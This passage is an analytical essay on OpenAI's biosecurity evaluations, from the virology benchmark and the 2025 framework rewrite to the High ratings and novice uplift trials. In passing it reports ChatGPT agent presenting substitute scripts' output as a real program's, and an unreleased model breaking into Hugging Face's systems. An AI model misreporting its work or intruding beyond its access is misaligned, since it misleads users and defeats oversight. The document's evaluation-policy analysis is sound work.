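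In June 2025, Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI had not specified a clear risk threshold for any of its biology tests. If OpenAI had already been using the 31% threshold in April 2025, o3 would have exceeded it by almost 13 points on SecureBio's figures. That result alone wouldn't have required a High rating, but OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why it discounted the result. By April 2026, when SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, passing the threshold no longer distinguished new models from one another.

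### From a high score to a real threat

The VCT is better evidence about danger than most earlier tests. ProtocolQA uses published protocols with artificial errors added, and an attacker could look up the correct versions. Another common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, mostly covers textbook knowledge. The VCT's questions come from problems that working virologists have faced and that a web search doesn't solve. For this reason, Ho and Berg considered it substantially more informative than either of the other two.

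A high score would mean little, though, if models could pick out the true statements in a list from their wording, without knowing any virology. Answer choices had already raised models' scores on the original ProtocolQA. The VCT seems less vulnerable to this problem, since Ho and Berg observed that models did better when they wrote their own answers than when they had to select every true statement. More lenient marking of written answers may explain some of the difference.

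SecureBio has since introduced VCT-v2, which is intended to be more resistant to shortcuts. This matters more as scores rise, because a higher score alone doesn't show whether a model has improved at virology or at exploiting the wording of the questions. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2 in SecureBio's testing, but doesn't describe how the new questions differ. If the two versions are otherwise equally difficult, Astra gained almost nothing from shortcuts in the original.

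A more serious objection is that a novice couldn't ask these questions. SecureBio concedes that asking them takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck. That is plausible, but the VCT doesn't test it. An expert wrote each scenario and knew which details to include. A beginner might leave out a crucial detail, or not notice that the experiment had failed.

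The VCT also measures only a single exchange, while a real user could have a long conversation with the model. Bryce Cai, a researcher at SecureBio, called the test "pretty limited" for this reason in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. A model could ask for missing details and so help a beginner more than its score suggests, or it could make an early mistake that a beginner would fail to catch.

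Sceptics also point to hands-on skill, which people learn by doing experiments and can't get from a written answer. Ho and Berg agreed that question sets miss this, but thought that sceptics somewhat overstate its importance. Experts who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses don't treat it as clearly more important than other obstacles, and some of this tacit knowledge can be put into words. A second obstacle is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to set up unnoticed. This is less of an obstacle for people who already work in one, and they may be the users whom good troubleshooting advice would help most.

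SecureBio asked some of its contributors whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but none of them was using language models at work, so they had little experience of whether a model's advice works.

Hendrycks and Hiscott nevertheless concluded that models like o3 raise the risk by orders of magnitude. They reasoned that only a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes, whereas hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. Their argument assumes that access to the model gives each user a virologist's abilities, but the VCT shows only that the model can answer a virologist's questions. The Active Site trial, in which language models didn't significantly improve novices' laboratory performance, is a reason to doubt their conclusion. SecureBio itself has been more cautious. In its annual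 summary, *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) called the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question" and made it a priority for the year.

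## How the April 2025 rewrite changed the thresholds

On 15 April 2025, just before it released o3, OpenAI replaced the framework it had used to rate o1. The rewrite removed the Medium level, moved some dangers to a lower level, took others off the scale, and changed how OpenAI decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release.

The original framework, OpenAI (2023), put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats into one category with four levels. The 2025 category covers only biological and chemical threats and has two levels.

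| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's information is about as useful as textbooks or search engines | No such level |
| Medium | It gives existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat | No such level |
| High | It enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives meaningfully better help that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | It gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
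| Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known one, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |

### Which dangers moved

OpenAI says in the change log of the 2025 version that it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is only half true, because Medium was also the highest rating at which a model could be released. OpenAI gave a better reason in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it wanted two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments. Dropping the lower ratings also removed an early warning for the public. The move from Low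 for GPT-4o to Medium for o1 showed that OpenAI's models had become useful to specialists. Since the rewrite, the public sees no change of rating until a model reaches High.

The rewrite also removed one of the two conditions for High. In 2023, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, even a weak one. OpenAI reasoned that a weak new threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. Under the 2025 text, help to an expert counts only at Critical, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI therefore removed a warning sign from High, the level that now matters most, though the change is likely to affect few models, because one that can help an expert invent a threat will probably also help a beginner with a known agent.

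The Critical threshold also lost a condition. A model that enabled anyone, trained or not, to create a known threat used to be rated Critical and is now rated High, because the new definitions reserve Critical for models that open new routes to severe harm and use High for those that amplify existing ones. But novelty is a poor measure of danger here, since a model that let any member of the public make a known pathogen could easily be worse than one that let a few experts design a new one. The 2023 rules would have let OpenAI continue developing such a model only with safeguards that reduced its risk to High, whereas the 2025 rules require only tighter security until release.

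The rewrite made High stricter in one way, by fixing the baseline for comparison at 2021. The 2023 text compared models with "existing resources" such as search engines, a baseline that rises as search engines add AI. But the new text is less clear about who counts as a novice. The old one gave the example of someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course, while the new one mentions only a basic relevant technical background. Neither version defines an expert.

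Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, found a bigger gap. In his post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he pointed out that the definition of High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. A large enough uplift study could estimate the share, but OpenAI would still have to decide what share makes a model High, and it has never published a cutoff.

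Nuclear and radiological threats became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not rate. OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. That is a fair reason to leave nuclear testing largely to governments, but a poor reason to stop rating radiological weapons, which disperse radioactive material and require neither a secret design nor fissile material. OpenAI's only comment on radiological weapons was that it would study nuclear risks first because they are probably much more severe.

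### Testing before and after safeguards

In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

A refusal lowers a test score just as ignorance does. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of troubleshooting questions correctly without safeguards, and refuses nearly all of them with safeguards. Its second score would be close to zero, but this wouldn't show how hard it is to get past the refusals. OpenAI called its old approach "flawed", and Stein-Perlman called it "deeply confused". The 2025 text is clearly better because OpenAI now rates what the model can do without refusals and judges the safeguards separately, in a Safeguards Report, using evidence such as experts' attempts to break them.

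Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. This sounded more alarming than it was, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could always have released a highly capable model if it thought the safeguards were good enough. The rewrite replaced that limit, which was too easy to meet for the wrong reasons, with a judgement by OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

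Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected to the removal of a promise, according to Fortune. In 2023, OpenAI had said it would test versions of its models fine-tuned, or given extra training, for the particular kind of misuse being tested. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify it. The change log lists twelve changes, including "more detail" on testing methods, but not the removal of this promise.

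OpenAI's implicit reason is that tests should match what an attacker could really do, and most attackers can't retrain a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. That is reasonable for misuse by customers but not for theft, because someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them however they like. OpenAI's security rules for High models are meant to prevent theft, and in 2023 it used the rating without safeguards to decide how much security a model needed, so the fine-tuned version is still the right one to test for that decision. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions anyway. If so, the rewrite changed little in practice, but OpenAI should have acknowledged that it was dropping the promise.

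Stein-Perlman also objected to the testing rules because ruling out a level requires an upper bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI concedes that any one round of tests gives only a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw those abilities out. Stein-Perlman proposed a safety buffer. If a model scores 45% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and better techniques typically add ten points, OpenAI should treat the model as if it had scored 55%. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't explain how.

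The timing of tests also changed. In the 2023 text, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The 2025 text requires tests before release, and earlier only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI said it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. It also extended the rules to powerful AI agents that it uses only internally, a change Stein-Perlman welcomed.

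### If a rival releases a dangerous model

A new clause covers cases where another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If an attacker can get help from a free rival to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's refusals prevent little harm but still hinder legitimate scientists.

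Before using the clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI could keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival and still weaken its safeguards considerably. If the rival's safeguards blocked 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 99%, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 70% and still be more protective, but it would answer 30 times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met. To decide that it was, OpenAI would have to believe that almost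 everyone it had stopped refusing could have got the same help from the rival.

Even so, Stein-Perlman supported the clause. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but he thought a promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than no promise. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. His position seems right, since a company under commercial pressure might otherwise weaken its safeguards and say nothing.

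However, under the same document, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this, so a rival's release could affect the decision without any announcement. The release couldn't change the rating itself, which is measured against the 2021 baseline.

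### How firmly the text binds OpenAI

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the commitments on safeguards are too vague to count as commitments. "Sufficiently minimize the risk" would be the right rule for a model of any capability, so it doesn't specify what a High model needs. The policy lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, such as measuring the effort experts need to defeat them, but the lists are illustrative and give no figure for passing any test. If experts took 20 hours to break a model's safeguards, two reviewers could both follow the policy and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient.

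OpenAI wants this flexibility so that it can tailor safeguards to each risk. That justifies different standards for biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't justify stating no standard for either. Stein-Perlman made a similar point about security, where the text lists principles such as multi-factor authentication without specifying which attackers OpenAI expects to keep out. He also noted that the 2023 promise of independent audits had become a conditional offer of outside testing. He called this "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had never kept the original promise.

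He was less worried about biological misuse than most of OpenAI's critics. He argued that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before anything larger, and that OpenAI could then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. This is the least convincing part of his post. OpenAI tracks biological threats partly because their harm may be immediate or irreversible, and the first successful misuse could itself start an outbreak.

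Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), led by researchers at the Australian National University, made a more sweeping criticism in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They analysed the framework's sentences using affordance theory, which studies how objects allow, encourage or force people to act in certain ways. They concluded that the framework "requests" tests for a small minority of AI risks but "demands" none, "encourages" OpenAI to release models with Medium capabilities, and "allows" the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones. Their example of a Medium release was o1, which OpenAI had rated Medium for both weapons and persuasion.

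The point about the chief executive's power to overrule or bypass the advisory group is correct, but it isn't a criticism of the rewrite, since the 2023 version gave the same power. The claim that OpenAI encourages Medium releases goes further than its evidence, which is the change log's explanation for dropping the Medium level. The 2023 version had already explicitly permitted such releases. The paper also says that the chief executive co-leads the board committee meant to oversee these decisions, but its source is a 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who led it in September 2025.

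The finding that the framework demands nothing depends heavily on how Coggins and colleagues define a demand. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they note that the framework is just a PDF file. No voluntary policy could meet that definition, so the finding is true but would be equally true of a much stricter policy. It is a good argument for regulation, which is how they use it, but it doesn't help much in judging OpenAI's thresholds. Stein-Perlman's complaint is more useful because OpenAI could fix the problem by publishing a standard.

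### How the new rules would treat o1

Under the 2025 text, o1 would still go through testing, and the Safety Advisory Group would receive the same mixed results that OpenAI published in 2024. The group could ask for deeper research, but it would almost certainly decide that o1 was below High, since OpenAI put o3 below High despite its stronger scores.

The rewrite would therefore have changed o1's label but not the decision to release it. OpenAI could release the model without a Safeguards Report or the security controls it requires at High. The system card might still report that o1 was useful to experts, the finding that had made it Medium, but this would have no consequences under the framework. o1's Medium rating for persuasion would disappear, because OpenAI now handles that risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

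If the outside experts who sought o1's help in designing novel weapons had found that it enabled them to develop a new agent of moderate danger, OpenAI's 2024 framework would have required it to rate the model High and reduce the risk to Medium before release. Today, the framework wouldn't require any safeguards in response to the same finding if there were no sign that the model could help novices enough.

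### The 2026 governance document

In May 2026, OpenAI added a legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but kept the 2025 policy. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document's Tier 1 sits below the tiers that repeat High and Critical. It roughly combines the old Low and Medium levels, because it includes both models that are barely more useful than a search engine and models that give experts minor help.

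The tiers come with examples, which the 2025 definitions lack. In the Tier 2 example, a model gives a non-specialist information that is hard to find online, similar to what an expert would tell them, and that makes successful troubleshooting possible. This is close to what SecureBio set out to measure with its virology test. If OpenAI had used this example in April 2025, it would have been harder to explain why o3, which outscored 94% of the virologists, was below High. But the examples don't answer Stein-Perlman's question about the share of novices, and Tier 1 already includes step-by-step guidance and some troubleshooting, so the boundary is still blurred.

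The category's name again includes nuclear and radiological risks, but they have no threshold, since Tier 2 mentions only biological and chemical threats and Tier 3 gives only biological examples. The document also defines severe harm much more broadly than the 2025 framework, to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But this has little effect on the ratings when the descriptions of High and Critical stay the same.

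One passage partly answers the objection about safety buffers. OpenAI now says it includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. The company doesn't say how large the margins are.

The rules for changing the document are also better. OpenAI must assess it at least once a year, submit material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publish the changes with reasons within 30 days. These rules might have prevented the unannounced removal of the fine-tuning promise, if OpenAI had considered it material. But they apply only to the governance document. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the original thresholds, needs only a yearly review, and changes to it go through the advisory group to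 OpenAI's leadership.

### Reaching Critical before the next rewrite

Stein-Perlman had also objected that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to a Critical model. The 2025 text requires a halt but doesn't specify which safeguards would end the halt. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The April 2025 rewrite did not change the thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework and needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this revision was already under way. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical under the existing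 text.

OpenAI halted only some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The halt began after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and lasted two weeks. OpenAI then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It developed new requirements for isolating and monitoring its models before restarting its largest run on 28 August. These may have been good decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted them from the framework, which was Stein-Perlman's point.

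The new requirements wouldn't fully suit biology, because many of them are meant to stop a model from breaking into other computers, whereas half of the Critical definition in biology is about an expert who uses the model to develop a new pathogen. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but in early December the latest version of the framework was still the one from April 2025, which contains no standard for the safeguards that a model rated Critical in biology would need.

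## ChatGPT agent is rated High without definitive evidence, July 2025

Three months after the rewrite, OpenAI rated a model High in biology and chemistry for the first time. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, belonged to the same family as o3 but could also finish long tasks by itself by searching many websites, operating a browser and running code. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating in almost the same words.

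### The argument for precaution

OpenAI argued that its previous models were already close to High and that the agent was slightly better. Each recent improvement might look minor, OpenAI wrote, but together they could take a model over the threshold. A company that compares each model only with the last one could keep releasing slightly better models without ever finding an improvement big enough to justify a new rating.

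This is a good reason to change the rating at some point, but it doesn't establish when. It applies to any model near the threshold, including o3, which OpenAI had described as "on the cusp" in April.

The precaution also blocked some legitimate uses, mostly by scientists. OpenAI put two automatic filters on all of the agent's traffic. The first picks out conversations about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, decides whether an answer would give dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second filter caught 84% of the dangerous ones, but about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it preferred to block some safe uses to catch more dangerous ones, and it planned to offer vetted institutions a less restricted version. A mistaken High rating would deny biologists some legitimate answers, while a mistaken lower rating might give a novice real help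 with a weapon. OpenAI didn't quantify either risk, but the second is so much more severe that it justifies acting on weak evidence.

The safeguards went further than the rating required. The definition of High covers novices, but OpenAI's analysis of how attackers might use ChatGPT agent also covered experts who wanted to make, modify or use a known biological or chemical agent. OpenAI said it had addressed the risks from both groups before launch.

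### What outside biologists found

Eight SecureBio staff members tested a helpful-only version of the agent, one without trained refusals. By OpenAI's account, they found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining information from many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

SecureBio tested the agent by hand, so the samples were small. It chose some questions that o3 usually got wrong and others that o3 always got right. On 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent did as badly as o3. On ten hard questions from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio set drawing on the expertise of very experienced biologists, the agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. All ten depended on a thorough search of the scientific literature. If the agent had been no better than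 o3, it would have scored four or more only about 5% of the time. Choosing questions that o3 fails gives any other model an advantage, but the same method produced no gain on the virology questions, so the improvement at literature research is probably real.

SecureBio learned little from two more question sets, on human pathogens and molecular biology. The agent's behaviour apparently changed during the testing. It stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's.

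The practical tasks gave mixed results. The agent designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly in nearly every run, and it partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen. But when it couldn't install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's, which an expert might notice but a beginner probably wouldn't. Two SecureBio virologists also questioned the agent for about ten hours. It was better than earlier models at finding obscure papers and could handle background, experimental design and protocols in one request, which they saw as a clearer path to harm.

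OpenAI separately invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its biological knowledge and troubleshooting at about the level of a specialist, but found it less reliable when it had to use tools. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields most, because these people already have the laboratory experience and judgement that beginners would still need. The model also made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

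These findings fit OpenAI's old Medium level, which covered models that help people who already have expertise, at least as well as they fit High. OpenAI could no longer use Medium, so it had to choose between a rating that required strong safeguards and no rating.

OpenAI also tested novices, but only with written quizzes. It hired people with backgrounds in science and engineering outside biology to take two one-hour quizzes, one on anthrax and one on abrin, a plant toxin. Each person took one quiz with the agent and the other with search engines but no language model.

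| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but the study couldn't rule out a smaller one. On abrin, the margin of error runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about 15. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, not the helpful-only model, so refusals may have lowered their scores. OpenAI presented the study as a test of its safeguards, and the result is weak evidence of whether the underlying model was High.

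### Did the rating come too late?

The results on OpenAI's own question sets do not explain why the rating changed between April and July. The agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology. Like o3, it beat the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge but fell short of the experts' pooled answers. Its score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA was the best of the models but still below the median expert's. The new evidence came from SecureBio and the seven experts, and mostly concerned research skills.

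It is hard to see why o3's results weren't enough for a precautionary High in April if this was enough in July. o3 had already outscored 94% of the virologists in SecureBio's study, and Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued that spring that companies shouldn't wait for proof. OpenAI wasn't surprised either, since it had predicted in June that some of o3's successors would be High.

OpenAI's framework bases the rating on what a model can do. If a model is High and its safeguards aren't ready, OpenAI is supposed to rate it High and hold back the release. This weakens the best defence of the delayed rating, which is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI had been working on its biological safeguards for more than a year, and a precautionary rating is easier to give once they are ready.

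### The four tests for High

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give a threshold for each of the four written tests it now uses for High.

**Virology troubleshooting** uses SecureBio's questions with the all-or-nothing scoring. The threshold is 31%.

The **open-ended version of ProtocolQA** tests whether a model can explain how to fix faulty versions of published protocols. The threshold is 54%. In 2025, OpenAI called this the consensus score of its 19 experts, but in the GPT-5.6 card it calls the same figure the score of an 80th-percentile expert, without explaining the change.

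**Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting** is the multiple-choice test, which covers every stage of making a biological weapon. OpenAI meant the answers to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. The threshold is 80%, the experts' pooled score.

**TroubleshootingBench** is the newest test and replaced the long written questions that OpenAI used in 2025. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used and changed several steps of any that came from a publication, so a model can't look up the correct version online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failed result. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. With only 12 people, this figure depends on the scores of two or three of them.

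GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models OpenAI released in July 2026, is an example of how test results contribute to a rating. This table compares it with GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
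| Tacit knowledge | 80% | See below | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Sol was well above the threshold on virology and TroubleshootingBench, and well below it on ProtocolQA. On tacit knowledge, OpenAI counted the GPT-5.6 family as passing because its cheaper model, Terra, scored 84.1% with refusals treated as correct answers. That made three passes out of four tests, and OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution. It was the first time OpenAI had rated the smaller models in a family High in any category.

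GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models on its own biology tests and no distinct jump in ability.

By these later standards, ChatGPT agent was a weak candidate for High. It scored below the current thresholds on both ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge. It would probably have passed on virology, since it performed about as well as o3, which scored 43.8% under the current scoring. TroubleshootingBench wasn't yet among the tests.

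ProtocolQA is now the only one of the four tests that gives any reason to doubt a High rating. One version of o3 scored 43% in April 2025, a figure that OpenAI later lowered. Fifteen months later, Sol scored 43.5% and Astra slightly less. Models probably got better at spotting serious errors in well-known protocols in that time, but some questions may have several reasonable answers while the marking accepts only one, which would keep even an excellent model's score low. Sol also scored above the median expert's 42%, so it would have passed all but the tacit-knowledge test outright if OpenAI had used the median as the threshold.

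### Why refusals count as correct answers

Safety training can make a model seem less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on the model's score by counting every refusal or incomplete safe answer as correct.

The two tacit knowledge scores fall on opposite sides of the 80% threshold. Astra's 63.3% is 38 correct answers out of 60, while the 90% score is 54 out of 60 because it counts the 16 questions the model declined as correct. The model got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%. To reach 80%, it would have needed to get ten of the 16 declined questions right. It would get about four right by guessing randomly and almost 14 at its usual accuracy. It would therefore probably have passed, unless the declined questions were much harder than the rest.

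Counting refusals as correct answers is suitable as a precaution, but it makes the scores a poor way to compare models. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so additional safety training can raise a model's score even if the model knows no more. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI warned that some large increases in score came mostly from its safety training.

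A helpful-only model would remove most of this uncertainty. OpenAI tested one for ChatGPT agent in 2025, on virology and ProtocolQA. It also had one for Astra, and reports that model's scores on the tests for Critical. For the High tests, it gives only the ordinary scores and the upper bounds. This didn't affect Astra's rating, which was High either way, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see whether OpenAI's models are still getting better at laboratory troubleshooting.

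### When a test is saturated

A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, usually because they all score near the maximum. OpenAI suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, because the best GPT-5.6 scores were lower than those of the older GPT-5.5, a drop it attributes to noise. That is plausible, because the margin of error is about nine points either way for a score of 84% on 60 questions, and about eight for a score of 48% on 156 questions.

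It is strange to call TroubleshootingBench saturated, though, when a model that scores 48% gets more than half of the questions wrong. Either the models still have a lot to learn about laboratory troubleshooting, or many of the questions are unclear, in which case the experts' scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI could find out which by having experts examine the questions that every model gets wrong.

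By September, OpenAI was considering retiring both tests. Of the current four, that would leave virology, which recent models pass, and ProtocolQA, which they fail. OpenAI would then need new tests or other evidence to justify the rating.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The opposite criticism of OpenAI's High ratings is that written tests don't show real uplift. Ho and Berg made this point about hands-on skill in an analysis for Epoch AI a month before the agent's release. The tests also don't include a beginner who has to use the answers.

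Active Site's trial tested this directly in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's evidence on o1, was one of the paper's senior authors.

The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

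The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type researchers use to deliver genes and isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which participants had used a model.

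On the main measure, four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference in the full group either.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if language models tripled the success rate, to about 20%. The confidence interval for the success rate with language models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

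Several less direct results suggest that the models did help somewhat:

- In cell culture, 69% of people with language models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that just missed significance. They also finished about six days earlier.
- Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people with language models completed 21 of them.
- When they combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that language models raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range was from 0.7-fold to 2.6-fold.

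The combined estimate deserves some caution because the team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The results for individual steps are more persuasive because almost all of them point in the same direction. They suggest that models helped more people get started and get further, but that most still failed to finish.

The participants' chat records help to explain this. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with language models ordered their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with language models found the models less helpful by the end than in the second week.

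That same summer, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent could design DNA fragments almost perfectly. The tasks differed, and experts had written SecureBio's prompts. Still, the contrast suggests that experts can get much more out of a model than beginners can.

### Novices at a computer

A second study from early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, including SecureBio's tests on virology, human pathogens and molecular biology. This comparison addresses Righetti's objection to testing a model by itself.

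The design is looser than Active Site's. For six of the eight sets, participants picked tasks from a shared spreadsheet that specified whether they would start with or without a model. The researchers assigned people at random only for the two longest sets. In one of these, a virology design problem, they gave the key scientific paper to the participants but not to the models. They acknowledge that this probably made the models' help look smaller, because finding the right paper is a large part of the work. They also couldn't rule out that people in the comparison group secretly used a model elsewhere, although most were hourly staff working on site with no bonus for correct answers.

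The study can show whether a model makes a novice better at planning and problem-solving, but not whether the novice could carry out the plan, which is where most of Active Site's participants failed.

### What the trials mean for stronger models

Active Site's trial is probably the closest public test of OpenAI's definition of High. The comparison group could use the internet but not language models, much like OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. Most participants fit OpenAI's description of a novice. The main differences are that participants worked with a harmless virus in a laboratory provided for them and had no reason to persist as a determined attacker might.

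The trial suggests that OpenAI's precaution was probably unnecessary for models from mid-2025. It also weakens the complaint that the High rating came too late, because models of o3's generation gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.3-fold improvement on the core tasks, again with wide uncertainty. If that is right, 1,000 novices like these would produce about 87 successes with language models and 66 without. OpenAI has never said whether a difference of that size would be "meaningful", so it is still unclear whether such modest help would count as High.

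Passing the written virology test is weak evidence that a model gives real uplift. o3 had already scored far above what is now the threshold, yet novices in the trial who used models of that generation did no better on the main measure than novices without them. This supports OpenAI's practice of treating its thresholds as warning signs.

The result is much less informative about the models OpenAI sells now. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger generations since the trial began. Better models should make fewer mistakes about sequences and materials. They may also be easier for beginners to use, since they can ask for missing details and plan further ahead. Poor manual technique and contaminated samples are harder for a chatbot to fix. The 2025 trial can't show which of these obstacles would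 hold back a novice who had GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion, but it hasn't said what result would be enough. A negative result with an older model shouldn't lower the rating of a much stronger one, so a new study would have to use a current model. It would also need more participants than Active Site had, or easier tasks, so that it could detect a doubling of the success rate. Until someone runs such a trial, keeping the High rating is the sensible choice.

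## The open-weight gpt-oss models and their outside reviewers, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after it rated ChatGPT agent High, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Fortune (2025) reported that they were OpenAI's first language models with public weights since GPT-2. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely in July because of security concerns.

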